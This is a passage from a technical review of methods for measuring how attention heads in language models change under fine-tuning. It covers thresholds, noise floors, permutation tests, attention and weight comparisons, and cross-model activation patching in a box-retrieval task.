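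If both tables have the same coefficient of variation $c$, the cosine similarity expected by chance is $1/(1+c^2)$. For the exponential distribution, this is 0.5.

### How thresholds create emergent heads

A study can count three kinds of heads by comparing their importance to a threshold. Emergent heads pass it only after fine-tuning, lost heads pass it only before, and retained heads pass it in both models. In the example, these labels depend heavily on the choice of threshold.

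| Minimum share | Emergent | Retained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.140 | D | A, C | B |
| 0.095 | H | A, B, C, D | none |
| 0.085 | F, H | A, B, C, D | E |
| 0.045 | H | A, B, C, D, F | E, G |
| 0.015 | none | all eight | none |

Head F counts as emergent at a threshold of 0.085, although its share rose by only 0.01. Head D, which had the largest gain, counts as emergent only at the highest threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.095 to 0.085 doubles the number of emergent heads.

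Park and colleagues call a head emergent if it belongs to the post-trained model's circuit but not to the base model's. They keep the 5,000 edges with the highest scores and then simplify the circuit with a threshold of 0.1. If such a threshold applies to raw scores, a change of scale alone can make heads count as emergent. Suppose the base model's raw scores equal its shares in the example, and the post-trained model's raw scores are twice its shares. At a threshold of 0.1, heads A to D pass in the base model, and F and H also pass after training. F counts as emergent because its raw score rose from 0.08 to 0.18, almost entirely because of the doubling, since its share rose only from 0.08 to 0.09.

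Zhao, Yin and Durrett count every head with a score above zero, the lowest possible threshold. A head passes if, in even one test example, it attends most strongly to a correct token when the model writes that token. Testing on more examples can therefore only lengthen the list. They also compare the full tables of scores by cosine similarity, which gives little weight to heads with very low scores.

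Using two thresholds separated by a gap makes the labels more robust. If an emergent head must have a share below 0.05 before training and above 0.09 afterwards, only H qualifies, and F no longer does. Heads whose share falls between the thresholds in either model get no label. The change in share should still be reported with the label, because this rule also leaves out D.

### The noise floor

A Spearman correlation of 0.74 between two models can only be judged high or low against the correlation that the same procedure gives when nothing of interest has changed. This noise floor depends on the model, the task, the number of prompts and the scoring method, so each study has to measure its own. The p-value that statistical software usually prints next to the correlation tests whether the two rankings are completely unrelated. For a base model and its fine-tuned copy, it will nearly always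 be tiny, and it doesn't measure how much the ranking has changed.

If the researcher has saved the scores for each prompt, checking whether training changed the ranking needs no further model runs. The researcher splits the prompts at random into two halves, ranks each model's heads on each half, and then compares the base model's ranking on the first half with the post-trained model's ranking on the second. Suppose the base model's own two rankings correlate at 0.90 and the post-trained model's at 0.88. A correlation of 0.87 between the two models would then give little sign that training changed the order, while 0.70 would mean that the rankings differ by more than the choice of prompts explains. The three correlations are directly comparable because each one compares rankings from separate sets of prompts of the same size. Averaging over many random splits reduces the effect of any single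 split.

Splits of one dataset share the same templates and vocabulary, so the next step is to repeat the measurement with newly written prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows how much such repeats can change the interpretation of a result. It tested whether models use different circuits to copy rare and common tokens, with three fresh datasets for each frequency band. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.366 between circuits from different bands and 0.385 between circuits from the same band. The first figure alone would suggest very different mechanisms, but circuits from the same band overlapped almost as little. Across five models, the gap between the two figures was 0.013 to 0.032, which was statistically distinguishable from zero in every model but similar in size to the variation between repeat runs.

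The same experiment suggests that a list of emergent components tends to include noise. Of the edges that appeared in the circuits of all five conditions (the four bands and a mixed control), 57–82% came up in all three repeats, compared with 1–2% of the edges found in only one condition. Adding these single-condition edges to the shared core improved copying, but by nearly as much on the other conditions as on the one where they were found. Whole heads are probably more stable than edges, but a head that appears in only one model's list deserves the same suspicion.

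The noise floor also depends on how the measurement is repeated. When Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets instead of resampling a fixed one, the average Jaccard index of their circuits rose from 0.56 to 0.79. Researchers should therefore report how they obtained their noise floor.

### Repeating with new seeds

Some scoring methods involve random choices of their own. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) ranks heads in models that process images, using small auxiliary networks that must first be trained. In one CLIP encoder, rankings from three seeds correlated at 0.989 or more and selected the same heads. In InternVL, the overlap between two runs fell from a Jaccard index of 1.0 in the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 in the deepest. InternVL was also the model where intervening on the selected heads had no effect, so it is doubtful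 that the method found anything there.

Perfect agreement between seeds can be uninformative if changing the seed changed nothing in the experiment. This probably happened in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which selected the same heads with all five seeds when the evidence in the prompt had a fixed arrangement. With random arrangements, the lists of heads for three seeds had Jaccard indices between 0.56 and 0.86.

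To support a claim about a kind of training, the researcher needs to repeat the fine-tuning from the same base model with new seeds, which change the order of the data and, with LoRA, the starting values of the adapter weights. Splitting prompts can show that one fine-tuned checkpoint differs from the base model, but not that another run on the same data would change the same heads. Suppose three runs raise head D's share by 0.09, 0.08 and 0.10, but head H's by 0.08, 0.01 and 0.00. Only the change in D looks like an effect of the training data. Three runs with 300 prompts each give three observations of the training, not 900, so the researcher should average over prompts within each run before comparing runs.

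Most evidence on how much heads vary between random seeds comes from pretraining. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch up to 50 times each. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other run. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. It also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so a noise floor measured on short prompts may be too low for long ones. Heads should be more stable across repeated fine-tuning runs, since every run starts from the same weights. It is still worth reporting the noise floor by layer, because the middle layers may vary more than the average suggests.

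Ordinary training also reorders heads gradually. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) ranked the heads of small models by how much their attention varies. On identical inputs, the ranking a quarter of the way through training had a Spearman correlation of 0.869–0.904 with the final ranking, rising to 0.945–0.966 at the halfway point. The paper also measured how much the loss rose when a fixed pattern replaced a head's attention. Across 118 heads of a single checkpoint, this increase had a correlation of only 0.72 with the variance score. Scoring the base model with one method and the post-trained model with another could therefore produce a difference as large as the one in the eight-head example, even without any training.

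### Testing a thousand heads at once

The bootstrap gives a range of plausible changes for each head. The researcher resamples the prompts with replacement, uses the same sample for both models, and recalculates all shares and changes. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of a head's changes form its interval. If head F's gain of 0.01 has an interval from −0.02 to 0.04, the data don't show whether its share rose or fell. When the prompts come from a handful of templates, the researcher should resample whole templates, because prompts with the same wording aren't independent.

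With 1,024 heads, testing each at the 5% level would flag about 51 even if training had changed none of them. A permutation test combined with a correction deals with this:

1. Divide each model's scores by that model's total, so that both are on the same scale.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two models' scores for that prompt, for all attention heads together.
3. Average over the prompts and record the change for every attention head.
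4. Repeat many times. An attention head's p-value is the number of shuffles with a change at least as large as the real one, plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one.
5. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05\,k/n$. The first $k$ attention heads count as changed.

The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also uses. It aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the heads on the final list, on average. Suppose the p-values in the example are 0.001 for H, 0.004 for D, 0.006 for B, 0.03 for G and 0.04 for E, and above 0.3 for the others. All five are below 0.05, but only H, D and B pass, because the cutoff is 0.025 for the fourth-smallest value and 0.031 for the fifth.

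The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can get. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares selected heads in a vision-language model with random sets from the same layers. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 250, it is 0.004, which is low enough to test one set of heads. But if 1,024 heads are tested separately with that minimum, none can pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure unless at least 82 reach it. About 20,500 shuffles would allow a single changed head to pass, and they take little compute because they reuse saved scores.

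A stricter alternative is to record only the largest change among all heads in each shuffle, and count a head as changed if its real change exceeds that maximum in 95% of the shuffles. This limits the chance of any false positives to about 5%, and a thousand shuffles are enough. Dividing each head's change by its standard error first keeps a few noisy heads from raising the threshold for the rest.

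None of these tests measures whether a change is large. Fine-tuning alters the weights, so with enough prompts almost every head will show a statistically significant difference. Researchers can identify the changes worth explaining by setting a minimum size in advance and comparing the results with those from a control model trained on unrelated data.

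## Comparing a head's weights and attention patterns

Importance scores can't show whether a head's role has changed. Of the other sources of evidence, the head's weights and attention maps take the least compute to collect. Weights require no forward passes, and attention maps require one per text in each model. Both can reveal that training has altered a head, but neither is enough to establish that the head does a different job.

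### Similarity of attention maps

On a text of $L$ tokens, a head's attention weights form an $L\times L$ table, with one row for each position that reads. To compare two models, a researcher gives both the same tokens, writes each table as one long list and takes the cosine similarity of the lists:

$$\mathrm{sim}_h=\frac{\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\,a'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}'^{\,2}}}$$

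Here $a$ and $a'$ are the weights before and after training. The head's score is the average over many texts.

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for the 144 heads of BERT-base. They fine-tuned the model separately on seven tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and compared attention maps before and after on up to 1,000 examples per task. The maps changed most in the last two of the twelve layers on every task except detecting duplicate questions. Because fine-tuning raised scores by 35.9 points on average, they concluded that these two layers encode the task-specific features behind the gain. The comparison doesn't establish this, because fine-tuning changed the maps and the scores together. Restoring the old attention patterns in those layers and retesting the model would check the conclusion more directly.

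The cosine similarity can also be high when the part of the map that matters has changed completely. Suppose a head attends only to the first token from 95 of a text's 100 tokens. From the other five, it attends only to the contents of a box before training and only to the box's label afterwards. The cosine similarity is 0.95, although the attention from all five tokens has changed. Flattening the map also gives sharply focused rows far more influence than diffuse ones. A row with all its weight on one token has a squared length of 1, while a row spread evenly over 100 tokens has a squared length of 0.01.

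Comparing single attention rows is therefore useful at the positions where the head should perform its role. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the row before and after fine-tuning is the share of attention that moved. If a row changes from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), that share is 0.7.

Comparing attention maps also requires its own noise floor. Running the same model twice on the same text gives identical maps and a similarity of 1, so any training looks like a change against that baseline. A control model fine-tuned on unrelated data, or repeated fine-tuning runs, can provide a useful baseline.

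### Why attention can move without affecting the output

A head's attention weights add up to one, so it must attend to something even when no token is relevant. In BERT, it often attends to the separator token that marks the end of a sentence. Attention can move between such tokens with little effect on the head's output if their value vectors are close to zero, as with the comma in the first section's table.

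Differences between attention patterns can also cancel when a head sums the weighted value vectors. Suppose each value is a single number, and three tokens have the values 2, 1 and 0. A head with attention weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) outputs 1, and so does a head with weights (0, 1, 0). The cosine similarity of the two rows of weights is zero, but later layers receive the same information.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested whether such changes distort comparisons of attention maps. They used a decomposition by Brunner and colleagues that splits the map $A$ into two parts. With one value vector per row in the matrix $V$,

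$$AV=(A^{\parallel}+A^{\perp})V=A^{\perp}V$$

because $A^{\parallel}V=0$. The part that remains, $A^{\perp}$, is the effective attention. Computing it takes a singular value decomposition of $V$, which finds every combination of tokens whose value vectors cancel. Subtracting each attention row's component along these combinations leaves the effective attention. In the example, both rows become (0.4, 0.2, 0). A BERT head's value vectors have 64 numbers each, so on a text of 128 tokens there are at least 64 independent ways to change a row without changing the output.

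On five GLUE tasks, Sun and Marasović again found that the last two layers changed most, so late-layer change in BERT is not just attention moving between patterns that give the same output. But effective attention also depends on the value vectors, which fine-tuning changes, so the same attention map can have different effective attention before and after fine-tuning. Using the base model's value vectors for both maps would isolate the change in attention.

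Effective attention is less suited to showing where a head reads. In the example, the first head puts no attention on the second token, but the effective weight there is 0.2. Effective weights can also be negative. Sun and Marasović used an image classifier from Kovaleva and colleagues to sort attention maps by their visual pattern. On one sentence-pair task, the share with vertical stripes, which mostly mark attention to separators and similar tokens, fell from 27.9% to 11.5% when effective attention replaced ordinary attention. The share with attention mainly inside one sentence rose from 4.5% to 32.6%. They took this as a sign that effective attention reveals more linguistic features, but the result is harder to interpret because the classifier was trained on ordinary maps, which contain no negative weights.

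The method also has little effect on short prompts. If a head's value vectors have 128 numbers and the prompt has 40 tokens, there are usually no exact cancellations to remove, even if some value vectors are tiny. Sun and Marasović discuss an alternative from Kobayashi and colleagues, which multiplies each attention weight by its value vector and measures the length of the result. This works at any text length and needs no decomposition. It gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) for the two rows in the example, which shows that the heads read different tokens but doesn't show that their outputs are equal.

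### Testing for named roles

Similarity scores measure how much a pattern changed, but not what it changed into. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, instead measured how strongly BERT's heads follow four named patterns: attention to nearby tokens, to grammatically related words, to tokens in the same sentence, and to the special tokens that mark the start and end of the input's parts. For each token $t$ they list the set $S$ of tokens that a head with the given role should attend to, and compute

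$$\beta=\frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}a_{ts}}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j}a_{tj}}$$

A head's score for a set of tokens, such as the special tokens, is its average attention on a token in the set divided by its average over all tokens in the text. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. If a 20-token text has two special tokens that together receive 0.6 of the attention, the score is 0.3/0.05, or 6.

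Pande and colleagues assign a role to a head if its mean score over 1,000 texts is significantly above 3. The test guards against a few extreme texts inflating the average, but the threshold is stricter for some roles than for others. In a 100-token text, a head with all its attention on two special tokens scores 50, while one with all its attention on the 50 tokens of its own sentence scores only 2.

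Depending on the task, between 42% and 89% of the heads that qualified as grammatical also qualified as local, since grammatically related words are often close together. We can't tell from the attention pattern which of the two relations such a head uses.

Pande and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on four GLUE tasks and compared average scores before and after in the first four, middle four and last four layers. The averages barely changed in the first eight layers. In the last four, attention to the special tokens fell, mainly because the separator received less, and attention within the same sentence rose. If heads attend to the separator when no other token is relevant to their function, as the researchers suggest, then more of the late heads had relevant tokens to attend to after fine-tuning.

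The evidence for this shift is weaker than for the roles themselves. The significance test checks whether a head has a role, not whether its score changed, and the comparison averages over 48 heads at a time. If one head gained a role and another lost it, the average could stay the same. A paired test would compute the difference in $\beta$ between the two models on each text, test whether the mean difference for each head is zero, and correct for the number of heads.

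### Distance between weights

Comparing weights takes even less work, because the result doesn't depend on a choice of texts. The simplest score for a matrix is its relative change, $\lVert W'-W\rVert/\lVert W\rVert$, where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the value and output matrices are scored separately, this measure counts changes that cancel, such as doubling one matrix and halving the other. Comparing the products $W_QW_K^{\mathsf T}$ and $W_VW_O$ avoids this problem.

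In a model with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, each product has 16.8 million entries, but there is no need to compute them all. With a head dimension of 128, the identity

$$\lVert W_VW_O\rVert^2=\mathrm{tr}\big[(W_V^{\mathsf T}W_V)(W_OW_O^{\mathsf T})\big]$$

gives the size of the product from two 128-by-128 matrices, and a similar formula gives the distance between two products. For queries and keys, there is a further complication in models such as Llama, which rotate both by an angle that depends on token position. The plain product then gives the exact attention score only for a token attending to itself.

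A large distance between the old and new weights may have no effect on the head's output, because training may have changed the matrix entries for a direction along which the residual stream never has a component. A much smaller change along a common direction can matter more. Multiplying the weight difference by actual residual stream vectors accounts for this, but the result then depends on the texts again.

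The table applies these comparisons to the four constructed cases from the first section, and adds a comparison of the head's output vectors.

| What training did | Attention map | Separate matrices | Matrix products | Output vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled the value matrix, halved the output matrix | same | changed | same | same |
| Moved spare attention to a comma | changed | same | same | nearly the same |
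| Weakened another head that copied the same word | same | same | same | same |
| Replaced a box's label with its contents at the position the head reads | same | same | same | changed |

Comparing the head's output vectors on the same text reveals the change of role in the last row and requires no extra forward passes. But an output can also change in length or direction while later layers still use it in the same way, so confirming a new role requires a causal test, such as swapping the head's output between the two models.

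### Whether the heads that move most matter most

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ALPS*, use weight distance to decide which heads to train. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on a task.
2. For every head in the base and fine-tuned models, compute the product $W_QW_K^{\mathsf T}W_V$.
3. Apply softmax to the product's entries, so that they become positive and add up to one.
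4. Measure the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two resulting distributions. This is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves.
5. Return to the base model and fine-tune it again, updating the query, key and value weights of only the 10% of heads with the largest distance. The other heads keep working with their old weights.

The score has weak theoretical support. The product would describe the head's operation only if there were no softmax and the residual stream varied equally in all directions. It also omits the output matrix, so it counts a doubling of the value matrix as a change even when halving the output matrix cancels it. In models with grouped-query attention, a change to one key or value matrix affects the scores of every head that shares it.

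Chen and colleagues tested the selection on three Llama models, with separate training for general instructions, mathematics and code. The table shows average scores over eight benchmarks. "Plain distance" means selecting heads by Euclidean distance instead of the ALPS score.

| Attention weights trained | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.54 | 38.97 | 51.16 |
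| None | 26.95 | 38.27 | 49.82 |
| Random 10% of heads | 27.25 | 39.73 | 50.44 |
| Top 10% by plain distance | 27.61 | 38.51 | 50.32 |
| Top 10% by ALPS score | 29.29 | 40.70 | 52.41 |

The heads selected by ALPS beat random heads by one to two points in every model. When the researchers reused the selected heads on new datasets for the same kinds of task, the lead was between 0.7 and 3.2 points. Heads chosen by the score therefore seem somewhat more useful to train, though the table has no error ranges.

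Selecting heads by plain distance was slightly better than random selection in the smallest model and worse in the other two. Since plain distance is the most direct measure of how much a head changes, this suggests that the heads that change most are not generally the ones that matter.

Choosing which heads to train by a fourth measure, cosine similarity, gave scores six to eight points lower than training no attention weights. Chen and colleagues suggest that cosine similarity overlooks local shifts in the weights. The poor result could also come from ranking heads by highest similarity, which would select those that changed least. Neither explanation easily accounts for scores so far below those of a model with all its attention weights frozen, so the comparison between measures calls for some caution.

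Good selections are also hard to tell from bad ones, because freezing every head's query, key and value weights lowered the models' average scores by at most 1.3 points. The one clear exception was the 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, which fell from 51.2 to 40.4. The same model's score on grade-school mathematics rose by about one point.

Even a reliable advantage in training wouldn't show that a head is important in the sense used in earlier sections. Chen and colleagues define task heads as those whose ablation lowers performance, but they select heads by weight distance and evaluate them by training them. These methods can give different results, because a head that already copies the right word in the base model may need no update, yet removing it could ruin the fine-tuned model's answers.

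### Word pairs and instruction verbs

The distance between a head's weights before and after fine-tuning doesn't show what the head has learned. In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to infer this from the query and key matrices. They compared LLaMA with Vicuna, its instruction-tuned version, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct.

One method takes, for each dimension of a head, the 100 words whose embeddings give the largest query values and the 100 that give the largest key values. It pairs words across the two lists and keeps only pairs with similar meanings or uses, according to a separate set of word vectors. The pairs that appear in the most dimensions serve as the head's description. The lists of top pairs for LLaMA and Vicuna differed more in later layers.

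Wu and colleagues then counted pairs that contained one of 45 instruction verbs, such as "write", "create" and "classify", and compared them with pairs for 3,000 common verbs. For each verb, they calculated the share of heads that had gained pairs among those whose number of pairs had changed, so 50% means no overall trend.

| Layers | LLaMA, instruction verbs | LLaMA, common verbs | Mistral, instruction verbs | Mistral, common verbs |
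|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 66.0% | 49.6% | 68.9% | 52.7% |
| 9–16 | 62.3% | 50.7% | 55.6% | 51.8% |
| 17–24 | 52.2% | 50.9% | 66.9% | 53.0% |
| 25–32 | 43.5% | 48.7% | 57.0% | 52.1% |

The difference between instruction verbs and common verbs was significant only in the first eight layers, with p-values of 0.005 for LLaMA and 0.011 for Mistral. Both results remain significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all eight comparisons. In LLaMA, the layers whose word pairs changed most were therefore not the ones most clearly linked to instructions.

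The method may favour early layers because it feeds word embeddings straight into every head, while in the running model only the first layer receives them in that form. In late layers, embeddings are a poor stand-in for a head's real input. The results also don't show that the heads attend more to instruction verbs in actual prompts, or that the model's answers depend on that attention.

### The dispute over late-layer change

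The BERT studies found that attention changed most in the last layers. These layers may be learning the task, but there are two more mundane explanations. Later layers are closer to the loss and may receive larger updates during training. Changes also accumulate along the residual stream, so a late head's attention map can change a lot even if its own weights hardly change.

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested the first explanation with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The study measured whole layers, not heads. Billa recorded each model's internal vectors for 290 short inputs at seven depths, before and after training. He then rotated one set to match the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining distance at each depth, on a scale from 0 to about 1.41. A line fitted to the seven distances sloped upward, meaning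 that change increased towards the output, in 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training methods.

Billa then repeated some runs with an "equal-step" control. After each training step, the control rescales each layer's update to 0.1% of the size of that layer's weights without changing the update's direction. If an ordinary step would change an early layer by 0.02% and a late one by 0.2%, both now change by 0.1%. A slope that came only from larger updates in late layers should disappear under this control.

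The result depended on the model and the training objective. BERT kept a positive slope on all four objectives tested. For further training on next-word prediction, the slopes of the four smaller decoder models were:

| Model | Attention and MLP | Ordinary training | Equal-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | one after the other | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125M | one after the other | 0.208 | 0.296 |
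| CodeGen-350M | in parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160M | in parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |

The slope survived in models where each layer's MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it, but shrank or vanished in models where both read the same stream in parallel. This pattern reversed at larger sizes: under the equal-step control, the slope was 0.099 in OPT-1.3B, which is sequential, and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B, which is parallel. Billa concludes that late-layer change comes from both update size and something in the model's own structure, in proportions that vary with architecture, objective and scale.

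The control can itself change the slope. On SimCSE, an objective that trains sentence vectors to be similar or dissimilar, the slope turned negative in all four decoder models, though only slightly in GPT-2. Billa attributes this to early layers that normally receive almost no gradient, because rescaling turns their tiny updates into large, mostly random ones. A slope that disappears under the control therefore isn't necessarily an artifact of update size.

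The baseline in the table is also slightly skewed because ordinary training used lower learning rates in earlier layers. In a 12-layer model, the first layer's rate was a little over half the last layer's. This can't explain the overall pattern, since other runs used the same rate in every layer and still had positive slopes. But it makes the sizes in the two columns harder to compare. For BERT, the ordinary runs also lasted three times as long.

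Equalising updates doesn't rule out the second explanation, because even if every layer changed by the same amount, the effects could add up along the residual stream and produce a positive slope. For a single head, a researcher can separate the effect of its own weights from that of its input by feeding the base model's residual stream into the fine-tuned head. If the attention map returns to its old form, the change came from earlier layers.

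The experiments give some support to the view that update size does not fully explain the change in BERT's late layers, although none of the objectives was a GLUE task. Billa did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so the question remains open for both. Ranking each head's change against the changes of other heads in its layer removes much of the influence of depth, because heads in the same layer read the same residual stream and are equally far from the loss.

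## Testing a head's function by exchanging activations between models

A researcher can test what a model uses a head for by replacing the head's output and checking how the answer changes. Using an output from the same model on a different prompt shows what information the head carries, while using one from the other model (base or fine-tuned) on the same prompt shows whether fine-tuning improved the head's contribution. Prakash and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it: Vicuna, trained on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat, trained on arithmetic. They concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced an existing mechanism without fundamentally changing how it works.

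### Finding the heads for the box task

Each prompt describes seven boxes and then asks about one of them, as in "The key is in Box M, the lamp is in Box T, … Box T contains the". The correct next word is "lamp". The description names each object before its box, but the question names the box first, so the model can't find the answer by looking for an earlier copy of the question's wording and repeating the word that followed it.

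To find the heads involved, Prakash and colleagues used path patching. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it. Path patching changes it for only one of them:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a noise prompt with a different question, labels and objects. Save every head's output.
2. Choose a sender, which is a head, and a receiver, which is a later head or the final logits.
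3. Recompute the receiver's input with the sender's output from the noise prompt and all other heads' outputs from the original prompt.
4. Finish the original run with this altered input and record the probability of the right object.

The score is the relative change in that probability:

$$\text{score}=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the score is −0.25. The researchers averaged this score over 300 prompts. They started with the heads whose direct path to the logits had the most negative scores, then looked for heads that affect those, and repeated this until they had four groups of heads.

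| Group | Token position | Apparent job | Heads found | Heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | the box's label in the description | collect information about that statement | 5 | 5 |
| Position detectors | the box's label in the question | work out which statement the question refers to | 25 | 20 |
| Position transmitters | last token | bring that position to the end of the prompt | 10 | 7 |
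| Value fetchers | last token | attend to the right object and copy it to the output | 50 | 40 |

The position transmitters affect the queries of the value fetchers, and so where those heads attend. Each earlier group affects the values of the next group, and so what that group passes on.

Path patching ranks heads but gives no cut-off, so the researchers chose the initial 90 and then pruned them. For each head, they removed up to 30% of the other heads in its group and measured how much the circuit's accuracy depended on it. They dropped heads that contributed less than 1%, which left 72 entries. Some heads work at more than one token position and are counted once for each position, so the 72 entries cover only 67 different heads.

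### The same heads in the fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues next kept these 72 entries in all four models and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. The last column gives the circuit's faithfulness, measured here as the share of the full model's accuracy that it retained.

| Model | Full model | Llama's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
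| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat (without LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The heads that Llama uses for the task clearly still matter in the other models. But a high faithfulness score is better evidence of how a model does the task as a whole than of how it improved. Goat's accuracy is 0.16 above Llama's, while the circuit's accuracy is only 0.07 higher in Goat than in Llama, so more than half of the gain depends on heads outside the original circuit. Vicuna's near-perfect score is little evidence about improvement because Vicuna is hardly better at the task than Llama.

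### What information each group carries

Two models can use the same heads for different purposes. To test for this, Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking (DCM), an existing method that searches for heads whose replacement changes the answer in a specified way. Each test consists of an original prompt, an alternative prompt and a target answer. The table shows one example, shortened to three boxes.

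| | Contents of the boxes | Box in the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | document in X, pot in Y, cross in Z | X | document |
| Alternative | book in A, cup in B, computer in C | C | computer |
| Target for heads that carry position | as in the original | X | cross |

The model processes the original prompt, but some heads' outputs are replaced with their outputs from the alternative prompt. If these outputs carry the object itself, the answer should become "computer", but if they carry only its position (third), the answer should become "cross", the third object in the original prompt. Neither prompt normally leads to "cross", so this answer is good evidence that the heads carry position. Researchers use similar tests with other target answers to find heads that carry the object or the box's label.

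Instead of trying every subset, DCM learns a mask $w_h$ for each head, which is 1 if the head keeps its original output and 0 if it receives the alternative one. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\text{logit}_{\text{target}}+\lambda\sum_h(1-w_h)$$

The second term penalises every replacement, so the method searches for a small set of heads that produces the target. With $\lambda=0.01$ and 1,000 training examples, it selected all 40 value fetchers in Llama as carriers of the object. It selected 5 of the 7 position transmitters and 14 of the 20 position detectors as carriers of position. The structure readers carried little of any of the three kinds of information, so their name is based on their attention patterns.

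"Position" here probably means a place in the sequence of box statements, not a distance in tokens. When the researchers put irrelevant words before the first box in the alternative prompt, swapping the position transmitters' outputs produced the target 35% of the time. An extra box statement at the start lowered this to 25%. None of the eleven variants exceeded 38%. A rate of 38% is well above the 14% expected from guessing, but it suggests that these heads are not the only source of the information.

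The researchers then swapped the outputs of the selected heads in the three fine-tuned models, using 500 new prompts for each test. Each group of heads carried the same kind of information as in Llama. The value fetchers transferred the object more reliably after fine-tuning, improving by up to 20% in Goat.

### Exchanging outputs on the same prompt

Cross-model activation patching (CMAP), which Prakash and colleagues introduced and Zhao, Yin and Durrett later applied to heads that retrieve information from long texts, tests where this improvement enters the computation:

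1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt, overwriting the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the base model continue with its own weights, and compare its accuracy with that of both unpatched models.

Replacing only the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to that of Goat or FLoat. Replacing the position transmitters' outputs also raised it well above normal, but by less. Accuracy could rise only if Llama's later layers could use the fine-tuned heads' outputs, so the two models must still encode this information in a compatible way. This supports the view that the mechanism survived fine-tuning.

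Such a swap transfers everything in a head's output, including parts unrelated to the function a researcher has identified. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying only an interpretable part of a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model raised accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying a few directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%. Showing that a value fetcher carries the object in both models therefore doesn't prove that the swap raised accuracy by supplying better object information.

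### How much the circuit grew

Prakash and colleagues also searched for circuits from scratch in Goat and FLoat. They found a circuit of 175 heads in each model, and they describe both circuits as approximate supersets of Llama's. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit, and they say the added components do the same jobs as the original ones.

Llama's circuit has 72 heads and Goat's has 175 partly because the researchers started with 90 heads in Llama but 200 in each of the other models. Pruning removed a fifth of the heads in Llama and an eighth in Goat, so starting with more heads in Llama might have left a larger circuit. Llama's circuit was also incomplete. Removing all 40 value fetchers reduced the circuit's accuracy to zero, but the full model still scored 0.19, so heads outside the circuit can partly compensate for the loss.

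"Superset" also overstates the overlap. Of Llama's 72 entries, 54 appear in the same group in Goat, and 54 do in FLoat. This is far more than chance would produce, but without a repeat search of a single model, we can't tell how much the method's results vary between runs. Goat and FLoat share only 40 of their 68 value fetchers, although they were trained on the same data and reach the same accuracy.

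Five of Llama's value fetchers appear among Goat's position transmitters: head 13 in layer 14, heads 13 and 18 in layer 15, and heads 3 and 28 in layer 18. These heads may have changed role, or they may only have changed how strongly they act along each of two paths, since both groups work at the last token and a head can affect the logits directly as well as through later queries. In FLoat, four of the five are still value fetchers. Only head 13 in layer 15 moves to the other group in both models, which makes it the best candidate for a real change. Swapping that head's output between prompts in all three models would show whether it now carries a position instead of an object.

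The DCM results don't fully support the claim that the added heads have exactly the same functions. In Goat, DCM selected 56 of 68 value fetchers, 15 of 28 position transmitters and 18 of 40 position detectors. Together, these make up about half of the 175 entries, compared with 82% in Llama. Because of the penalty, DCM can leave out a head that carries the right information but is redundant. Still, these tests identify a function for each group, and individual heads in the group may do something else.

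When Prakash and colleagues kept only Goat's circuit in Llama and replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77. This closes about two thirds of the gap to Goat without any fine-tuned weights or activations. They suspect that some of the other heads push Llama away from the right answer. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped partly by reducing this interference, not just by enhancing the circuit. Transferring the outputs of heads outside the circuit from Goat to Llama would help test this.

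### Whether the improvement arises upstream

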